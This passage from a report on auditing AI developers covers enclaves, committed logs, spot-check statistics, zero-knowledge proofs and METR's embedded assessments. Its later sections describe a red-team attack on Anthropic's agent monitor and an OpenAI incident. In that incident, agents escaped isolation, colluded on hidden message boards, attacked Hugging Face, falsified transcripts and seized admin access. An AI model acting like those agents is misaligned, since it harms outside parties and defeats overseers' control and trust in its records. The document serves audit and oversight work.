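The ICML paper offers three deployment layouts, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might agree to take part. The 2024 team pointed out that the developer, the auditor or an outside cloud company can in principle host an enclave. If the developer hosts it, the developer keeps its weights but has physical access to the machine that holds the auditor's questions. If the auditor hosts it, the auditor keeps its questions but has physical access to the machine that holds the weights. If an outside company hosts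 it, both sides depend on a third party, though one with less reason to want either secret.

According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the instruments still have to be built and tested. Pour Demain has tried an early version. It ran the UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens, a free tool for examining a model's internals, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave covering eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) of Tinfoil, which provided the enclave, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the tool worked well enough. The test showed that white-box tools can run on a very large model in an enclave, but a developer with secret weights would still have to be persuaded that the output channel is safe.

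### Cost and scale

For ordinary use on modern GPUs, enclaves add little time. A Stanford chat prototype took less than 1% longer with a mid-sized model and long inputs, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). Enclaves add more time on older or less suitable hardware and with white-box tools.

| Model and task | Extra time caused by the enclave | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, long inputs | Less than 1% | Hazy Research |
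| GLM-5.1, ordinary use | 6.7% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| GLM-5.1 with white-box tools | 33.4% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Llama 3.1 8B on four processor cores | About 11% | Schnabl and colleagues |

The white-box figure is higher because the main processor has to send the GPU its instructions one at a time, and in an enclave everything that passes between the two needs encryption. The GPU itself still computes at nearly full speed. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single command, but the recording skips the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens turns it off.

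In timings for another model, most of the slowdown came from the tools rather than the enclave. A task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think part of the enclave's share is avoidable, because the software could turn off recording only for the layers the auditor is studying.

The Cambridge prototype was far more expensive, mainly because it did not use a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48.

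Scale is a harder problem than speed. Pour Demain's test shows that enclaves are no longer limited to one GPU, the limit described in papers from 2025, but the largest models need more than one machine. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Just storing it would fill 25 GPUs like the one in the Gemini pilot. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, finds current enclaves generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale.

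Trask, Messing and colleagues name groups of connected machines as their next step. Encrypting the connections would protect the data sent between machines, but an observer might still learn about the model from when and how often the machines communicate. The 2024 team listed this as a problem for future research.

Audit funding may not have to cover all of this development, because companies want enclaves for other reasons. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Apple's private AI service would also run on Google's enclaves, with technology from Intel and NVIDIA. Anthropic has published a white paper on using enclaves to protect customers' conversations and model weights in everyday service. If a developer already runs its products this way, adding an audit should be much easier than building an enclave for one test.

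### What still rests on trust

An enclave moves much of the trust from the machine's operator to the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's certification keys leaked, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. A manufacturer could also cooperate with the cloud company to defeat the protection. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that an enclave gives a user strong assurance only if the user believes the two companies have too little incentive to collude. They also note that the lowest layers of software are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim.

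Outsiders can inspect more of those layers than they once could. AMD and Intel have published the source code of important components, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024). But auditors cannot rebuild the lowest layers themselves and compare the hashes, so they still have to trust the manufacturer about what a chip is running.

Even an honest manufacturer can make a chip with flaws. Schnabl and colleagues list three classes of attack that researchers have found:

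- Side-channel attacks infer secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory use, without decrypting anything.
- Active attacks interfere with the enclave while it runs, for instance by disturbing the signals between it and the rest of the machine.
- Memory-aliasing attacks confuse the processor about which part of the memory it is using.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates. The attestation includes the version of the chip's software, so an auditor can refuse to use an enclave that lacks the latest fix. This check doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology cannot secure an entire system on its own. It advises users to adopt it only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and to allow for the remaining risks.

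Repeating a test in enclaves on chips from different manufacturers makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the weights and questions easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of two enclaves, independently of the other. The chance of forging matching results falls to 0.25%, because the attacker has to break both, but the chance of stealing the weights or the questions rises to 9.75%, because breaking either one is enough. Repeating the test therefore makes sense when the main worry is a false result and the material is not very sensitive. An auditor with a dangerous biology test should probably use one carefully chosen enclave.

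Physical access is a particular problem when auditing a frontier developer. A developer that fears losing its weights has good reason to insist on using its own building, where its staff would have unlimited time alone with the machine. The FAR.AI report says that current enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second, openly designed processor that checks what the chip does. The device would erase its keys if anyone tried to open the case. This hardware still needs substantial development, so for now an auditor might ask for a neutral site, or for cameras and seals on the developer's machine.

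## Checking a result the auditor did not see computed

A developer will run many log searches and tests on its ordinary computers, where no enclave attests to the software. The auditor receives only an answer, for example that the company's AI agents switched off a monitor 41 times last year. That answer is correct only if four claims are true:

- The company used the right model or dataset.
- The records were complete.
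- The agreed program ran.
- Nobody altered the output.

A dishonest company could search the transcripts of a better-behaved model, leave out one research team's transcripts, run a program that recognises only one kind of monitor, or report 41 when the program counted 410.

In a blog post about AI services, Grace Kind makes a similar list for customers, covering the input, the settings, the model and the output. The list leaves out completeness, because a customer who checks one reply knows whether it arrived. In an audit of stored records, completeness is usually the hardest claim to check, since a deleted transcript leaves nothing to examine.

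### Fixing the records before the question

A company can publish a commitment to its files before the auditor asks anything. The simplest commitment is a hash. The company joins a long random number r to the file and publishes

c = H(r ‖ file)

The value r keeps the hash from revealing anything useful about the file. Without it, someone who suspected that the file was one of ten candidates could hash all ten and see which one matched. The company also cannot later find a different file that matches the hash.

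The company can hash each conversation separately, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until only one value, the root, remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the auditor check one conversation without seeing the rest of the log, whereas checking a single hash of the whole log would require all of it. To show later that a conversation belongs to the log, the company produces the conversation, its random number and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a log of 250 million conversations, that means 28 hashes, or 896 bytes at 32 bytes each.

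The timing of the commitment matters as much as the mathematics, because a company that commits after hearing the question can first remove the conversations that would count against it. If it has to lodge a new root with an outsider every night, it must decide that night what to hide, before hearing questions that may come a year later. Customers can still have their conversations deleted, because the company can erase the text and the random number and keep the hash. The auditor can then count the deleted entries and ask about any week that has unusually many.

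Commitments also help identify models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about it. An ID works only if the company assigns a new one after every change, whereas a hash of the weights changes whenever the weights do. The company should commit to its standing instructions, filters and settings in the same way, since changing any of them can alter the model's behaviour.

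A commitment preserves the company's records, but it doesn't show that they are true or that the company ran the auditor's program on them.

### Rerunning a random sample

Suppose a company runs a labelling program on its committed log, then commits to the label it gave each conversation. The auditor picks some conversations at random, repeats the labelling and compares the results.

If a share f of the labels is false, one random pick finds a correct label with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent picks all find correct labels is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false label is

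1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance, the auditor sets (1 − f)^k to 0.05 and solves for k:

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

The auditor needs 59 reruns at f = 5% (58.4 rounded up) and 299 at f = 1% (298.1 rounded up). For small f, the number of reruns is close to 3/f.

| Share of false results | Reruns for a 95% chance of catching one | Reruns for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
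| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 299 reruns are as informative for a billion conversations as for a million. If the log is small and the auditor never picks the same conversation twice, the formula slightly understates the chance of detecting a problem.

A company with something serious to hide may need to falsify only a few records. If it relabelled three damaging conversations out of 100,000, an auditor who reran 299 at random would have only a 0.9% chance of catching at least one. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling from records where a false label would help the company. If those three were among 1,000 conversations that mention weapons but are labelled "harmless", 299 random reruns within that group would give the auditor about a 66% chance of catching at least one.

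The auditor must choose the sample after the company has committed to all its results. Some automated systems save a step by deriving the choice from a hash of the commitment, but then a cheat can keep making slightly different commitments until the sample misses the false work. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for spot-checking AI replies, allows for 2^64 such attempts. If half the work is false, keeping the cheat's overall chance below 2^−40 requires

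2^64 × (1/2)^k ≤ 2^−40

This gives k = 104, and Song uses 105 for each of three groups of samples. If the auditor draws the random numbers after the commitment, the company has only one attempt, and the auditor needs far fewer reruns.

Song points out that a rerun requires the weights, the full input and the random seed. An ordinary customer has none of these for a closed model, so the auditor has to work at the company, use an enclave or find a neutral site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider rerunning part of a country's declared computing work in a data centre that both sides trust, and expect such a centre to be hard to arrange. Wherever the rerun happens, the auditor has to install a fresh copy of the agreed program, because rerunning a copy that the company had altered would only reproduce the false result.

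### When honest reruns disagree

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Even if the company stores and reuses the random seed, the replies may differ because computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a single changed token then changes every later one.

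The auditor therefore has to ask whether two results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a company reports that its model refused a dangerous request in 490 of 500 runs, and the auditor's own 500 runs produce 480 refusals. With an average refusal rate p of 97% and n runs on each side, the typical chance difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.97 × 0.03/500) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The observed difference is 2 percentage points. Even with honest reporting, two sets of runs would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. If the same rates came from 2,000 runs on each side, chance would produce a difference that large only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

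False alarms can also cause spot checks to miss a small amount of cheating. If harmless differences set off an alarm in 1% of reruns, an honest company will get about three alarms in a sample of 299. The auditor would therefore have to see perhaps nine alarms before concluding that something was wrong.

Comparing a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), with an allowance for rounding, is a sharper test than comparing text. *TOPLOC* stores compact fingerprints of these activations. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of hardware. However, the checker needs a copy of the model, so for a closed model, someone inside the company or a program in an enclave must again run the check.

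Any allowance for rounding also lets a provider take small shortcuts. Song measured how much work a provider could skip in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by ignoring earlier text that barely affected the output. The upper limit was 12–15% of the computation for inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for inputs of 16,000 to 32,000. Such shortcuts should hardly change what the model does, so they might concern a safety auditor less than a customer who pays for the full computation.

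A company could also misreport a result and blame the random noise added to protect privacy. If the agreed noise is usually smaller than 6, the company could report 4 instead of 9. To prevent this, the company can commit to a secret random number before the auditor sends a second one, and the program can generate the noise from both numbers. Neither side can then control the noise, and the auditor cannot subtract it without knowing the company's number. A cleared reviewer could later open the commitment and check that the reported number is the true result plus the noise.

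### Looking for records that are missing

Reruns can't reveal a missing conversation, because the auditor can pick only from the records the company committed to. To detect omissions, the auditor needs to learn about some events from another source.

The auditor can check for missing conversations by planting some. It opens ordinary accounts without telling the company and holds conversations that the query should count. After the company has committed to its log and its answer, the auditor names the accounts, and the company must produce each planted conversation from the Merkle tree with the label the program gave it. If the company has dropped 5% of such conversations at random, planting 59 gives a 95% chance that at least one will be missing, by the same formula as for reruns.

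The auditor can also use planted records to measure the program's accuracy. If all 60 planted conversations are in the log but only 48 have the right label, the program probably misses about a fifth of similar conversations, and the auditor can adjust the total.

A company may recognise the auditor's accounts from their payment details or unusual behaviour and deliberately keep those records. Some requests are too dangerous to plant, and an outsider cannot plant a transcript in a system that only employees and internal agents use. A company that removes only its most embarrassing conversations will probably keep the milder ones the auditor invented.

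The other way is to start from events that somebody else recorded. Financial auditors routinely check in both directions. They look for the invoices behind entries in the company's books to find invented transactions, and they look for the entries that match invoices to find omitted ones. An AI auditor could start from users' complaints, a business customer's logs or messages between staff, and check whether the matching record is in the log being audited. METR traced a sample of messages during its work inside Anthropic.

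Auditors can use computing records to estimate the most activity a company could have hidden. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check the entries. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records cover 7 million, the unexplained work is at most 200,000 chip-hours. That is a small share of the total but could still be enough to run many copies of an unrecorded agent.

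*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more direct independent source. Network taps would record the traffic entering and leaving the servers, and inspectors would compare random samples with records the operator had committed to earlier. They would do this on machines with no outside connection so that the captured traffic could not leak. No frontier developer is known to have accepted anything like this for an audit, and it would be a large intrusion if the auditor only wanted a monthly count. It would better suit an international agreement, which is the use the institute's researchers mostly have in mind.

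### Recognising a model by its answers

Model substitution means giving the auditor a different model from the one the company uses or sells. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, warns that providers may instead deceive customers, secretly using a smaller model than advertised to save money. Song lists subtler ways to cut costs, such as storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, shortening the hidden reasoning and reusing an old answer to a similar request.

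An auditor without the weights can check for a substituted model by sending the same prompts many times to the tested model and to the public product, then comparing how often each reply occurs. Suppose that, when asked to name a colour, the tested model answers "blue" 70% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. With about 100 queries to each, this difference would be three times the typical chance error.

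Detection becomes much harder if the company sends only some requests to the substitute. If it diverts 5% of them, the public product will answer "blue" 69% of the time. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 1, and the auditor needs about 38,000 queries on each side, because the number of queries grows with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks. Using many different prompts only partly solves this. Song describes substitution at low rates as undetectable from the visible text alone, and according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), judging a model by its output alone is unreliable.

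A difference in answers doesn't prove that the company substituted another model, because the same weights will also answer differently under new standing instructions. Matching answers are weak evidence that customers get the tested model, since the company may recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to that model. Fingerprinting through outputs is most useful as a low-effort way to find what needs further investigation, and it works best from accounts that resemble ordinary customers'.

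### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation on committed files gave a particular result, without showing the files. There are three steps:

1. The company publishes commitments to the weights or data.
2. It runs the agreed computation and produces the result with a proof, which is a file of numbers.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments, the agreed program and the result. This takes no access to the weights and far less work than repeating the computation.

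Checking can be cheaper than computing because a random test is very good at exposing errors. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company states that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. The direct check repeats all n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes only 3n² multiplications, which for n = 4,096 is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides can still match by chance. The probability of that is at most 1/p when the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, as hours do at 12 on a clock. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and draws the random numbers from an even larger set.

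In a full proof the checker never sees A, B or C, and the company has to prove relations like this one about tables it has only committed to. The other steps of the program must become equations too. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, for example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, whose audit protocol dates from 2024, require that

(c − a)(c − b) = 0

so that c must equal one of the two, and that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. The random numbers usually come from a hash of the commitments, so the company can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

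These equations need whole numbers, but companies run their models with rounded decimals. The usual solution is to build a whole-number version of the model and prove what that version did. The whole-number version behaves much like the original but not identically, which is a problem when an auditor wants proof about a real product.

### From image classifiers to a 400-billion-parameter model

Two papers from 2024 applied such proofs to audits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces a protocol called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, such as a search for a copyrighted picture, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it was computed correctly.

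ZkAudit worked on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. An audit cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The developer still had to reveal the model's architecture. The method also can't detect manipulated training data, so a developer could alter the data first and then correctly prove that it had trained on them.

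*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can prove that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on a public set of questions. Anyone can then check the score without querying the model or trusting the developer's report.

The models in such proofs have since become much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took about six and a half minutes to run on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only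 earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

| System and model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, MobileNet v2 | One training step on one image | 47.5–328.3 seconds | 10 milliseconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
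| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 17 seconds | Yes |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token and the systems prove different things. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text. A looser option checks every token of a stored reply, but not whether the company sampled them correctly. A reply that the company has cut short still passes. Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and where the model stopped. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

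FlashProve has machine-checked proofs that its protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing about the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code agree in every detail. No formal proof covers the program that produces the proofs, and a mistake there could leak weights. A mistake in the checking program could cause it to accept a false result. As a safeguard, the release includes a second, slower checker written in the proof language Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

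Producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running Maverick normally. A company is unlikely to prove every reply, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. Proving a safety test of 12,000 prompts, with 1,024 tokens for each prompt and reply, would take about 31 hours on one H100. Each study in Anthropic's pilot had 250,000 conversations. Proving their labels would take about 27 days on the same chip if the conversations were the same length and the labelling model were similar to Maverick. A hundred million conversations would take almost 30 years. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly concludes that full proofs suit audits on demand, while sampling or trusted hardware is better for a constant stream of requests.

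Sampling can also make proofs faster to produce. In the "lightweight" method of 2026, the company commits to every intermediate number in a run and then reveals only a few that the checker picks at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model on which zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, the checker is more likely to miss a small deviation, and the revealed numbers include some of the weights.

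Proofs of training have made less progress. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length and randomness of training runs, in which each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 130.6 seconds to prove the covered work for one 512-token challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a trillion-token training run would take about 8,000 years on one machine, so an auditor could check only samples of the run.

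A zero-knowledge proof hides the company's material from the auditor, but the company has to read the auditor's questions to run them, so a test whose questions must stay secret from the company still needs an enclave.

### Connecting the tested model to the one in use

No single method supports all four claims, but an auditor can get good coverage by combining several, such as nightly commitments, a few hundred reruns and a few dozen planted conversations.

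| Method | Right model or dataset | Complete records | Agreed program ran | Output unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment before the question | Fixes which files count, but another method must show their use | Exposes later removals only | No | No |
| Rerunning a random sample | Yes, if the rerun uses the committed files | No | Yes, unless few results are false | Yes, if the auditor can also add up the total |
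| Planted records | Partly, by showing that the log contains known events | Yes, for records the auditor can plant | Partly, through the labels on planted records | Partly, through the same labels |
| Tracing from an independent source | Partly, by showing that the log contains known events | Yes, for events the source recorded | No | No |
| Fingerprinting through outputs | Weak evidence, especially for similar models | No | No | No |
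| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the committed files | No | Yes | Yes |

In this table, "right model" means the model the company agreed to test. Even a perfect proof of a test score doesn't show which model customers get the next day. To prove that customers get the tested model, the company must show that its live service uses weights, instructions and filters with the same hashes as those in the test.

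Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in enclaves during both testing and ordinary service. Alternatively, an auditor could use zero-knowledge proofs, collecting live replies through ordinary accounts and only afterwards demanding proofs for a random selection. If the auditor checks 299 replies and all pass, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of replies to accounts like these come from another model. The company would have to keep what it needs to produce the proofs, and it must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

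Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version of the model disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, an honest 100-token reply from the ordinary model would almost certainly contain at least one disagreement, so the company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or the auditor would have to accept a looser match. Song's design checks the real computation within a rounding allowance, but at its default setting a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Limiting the skipped work to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking.

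Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a system is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because developers also want to know if an insider has tampered with their models. Such proof would also help show when an audit finding has expired. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, and a published hash of the live system would show any change to the weights or filters.

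Models that run only inside the company are harder to check, because an auditor can't collect replies through a customer account. The company could prove that one server runs the tested version while another runs something else. To rule that out, an auditor needs a complete list of the machines and a way to verify it, which usually means having people inside the company.

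## Outside auditors working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can ask an engineer which machines are missing from a log, or look at the monitoring software while it runs. The weights, training data and logs stay with the company, as they do with a distributed query. However, the company has less control over what information leaves, because staff can check a query's output before releasing it but cannot check what a visitor remembers.

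METR carried out the first two embedded assessments of frontier developers, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Between the two assessments, it completed another project in which four companies supplied models and information without hosting a team.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with permission to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported that month that the employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to METR, none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

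*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who could only send in a program would probably not have known to look for it.

The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public got a general account. The secrecy is justifiable because a list of ways to get past a monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But it left the public relying on the judgment of one visitor who had seen part of one system, in a review that an Anthropic employee had initiated.

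### The same inquiry at four companies

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the companies' own agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR concluded in its public report that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

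This is the nearest existing case of one inquiry put to several developers. METR did much of what a coordinating centre would do by writing the questions, collecting the answers and combining them. But the companies described their own practices instead of running the same program on their records, so companies with different practices could have given similar answers. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though a regulator would usually want such comparisons.

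The companies took part on condition that each could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved the release of any of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies besides the four that finished had started and withdrawn. If companies tend to leave after an unfavourable private report, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole, even if everything written about them is true. The right to withdraw also gives a company leverage even if it never uses it, because the evaluator knows it could lose the whole case over a dispute.

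METR could have removed much of this uncertainty by announcing the participants at the start, though some might then have refused to join. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder exit clause that would let a company block the findings, but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

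However, no company could veto the report itself. METR sent each one a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

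OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, to answer questions about the data and fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the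 extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The public therefore learned much less about OpenAI's conduct than about the agents' behaviour.

### Who chose the transcripts

The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It asked for data, and OpenAI put the datasets together.

The first set had about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found them by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Such a set is useful for working out how an attack happened, but not for estimating how many agents were willing to join in. If the search picks out agents because they took part, nearly every agent in the set will have taken part.

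For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board during the incident. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The team could now estimate how often agents on the board joined the attack. Of 533 active there when it began, more than 90% joined. The new set still left out agents that never found the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests.

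To check for missing transcripts, the team used a copy of the board itself, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. By the sampling formula for reruns, a missing share above 3% would be unlikely if all 100 messages matched. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, so the team estimated that it could read a little over 90% of the activity.

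This was a good check for accidental omissions but a weaker one for deliberate omissions. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so if someone had removed an agent from both, the check would not have detected it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no evidence to the contrary.

The agents were also a possible source of error. They had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the team found was a small test. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to machines that ran it. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

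The team also could not query the main model in the incident, a research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could study only what the model had already done. The team could not, for example, give it the same tasks under different instructions to see whether it still joined an attack.

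### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and 1,300 would take a full-time reader about 65 years. The team had six days, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI eventually raised the processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

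Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. For instance, it left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to trust much of it without checking.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. METR found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

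If a model consistently excuses agents like itself, its summaries will all lean the same way, and reading more transcripts won't even out the errors as it tends to when they are random. An auditor could test for this bias by having an unrelated model read some of the same transcripts. An open-weight model could do that on the company's own machines, so the transcripts would not have to leave. It might be less capable than Sol, but investigators could use disagreements between the two to decide which transcripts to read themselves.

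### The cost of depending on an invitation

OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the public report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement helps readers, but they cannot check it.

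METR acknowledges that two concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It relies on good relationships with developers, and its conduct might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. In the four-company project, these concerns led METR to offer the silent exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports and says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

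A commenter on the summary of the four-company report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is generally true when access is voluntary, though a company's need can grow quickly after a public incident. OpenAI had a good reason to want a credible outside account of the Hugging Face attack, and it gave METR much better data when METR pointed out the gaps. A company with no incident to explain has less reason to cooperate this way.

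Charnock and colleagues conclude from these cases that longer reports are not enough. They want clearer commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers cannot block the findings.

### Seven design choices

Their September 2026 paper sets out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle before an embedded assessment begins. It focuses on the risks of AI that developers use inside their own companies.

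| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, agent security and permissions, model alignment, and other areas | At least monitoring, security and permissions, and alignment |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | Use all of these, with access equal to that of staff who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
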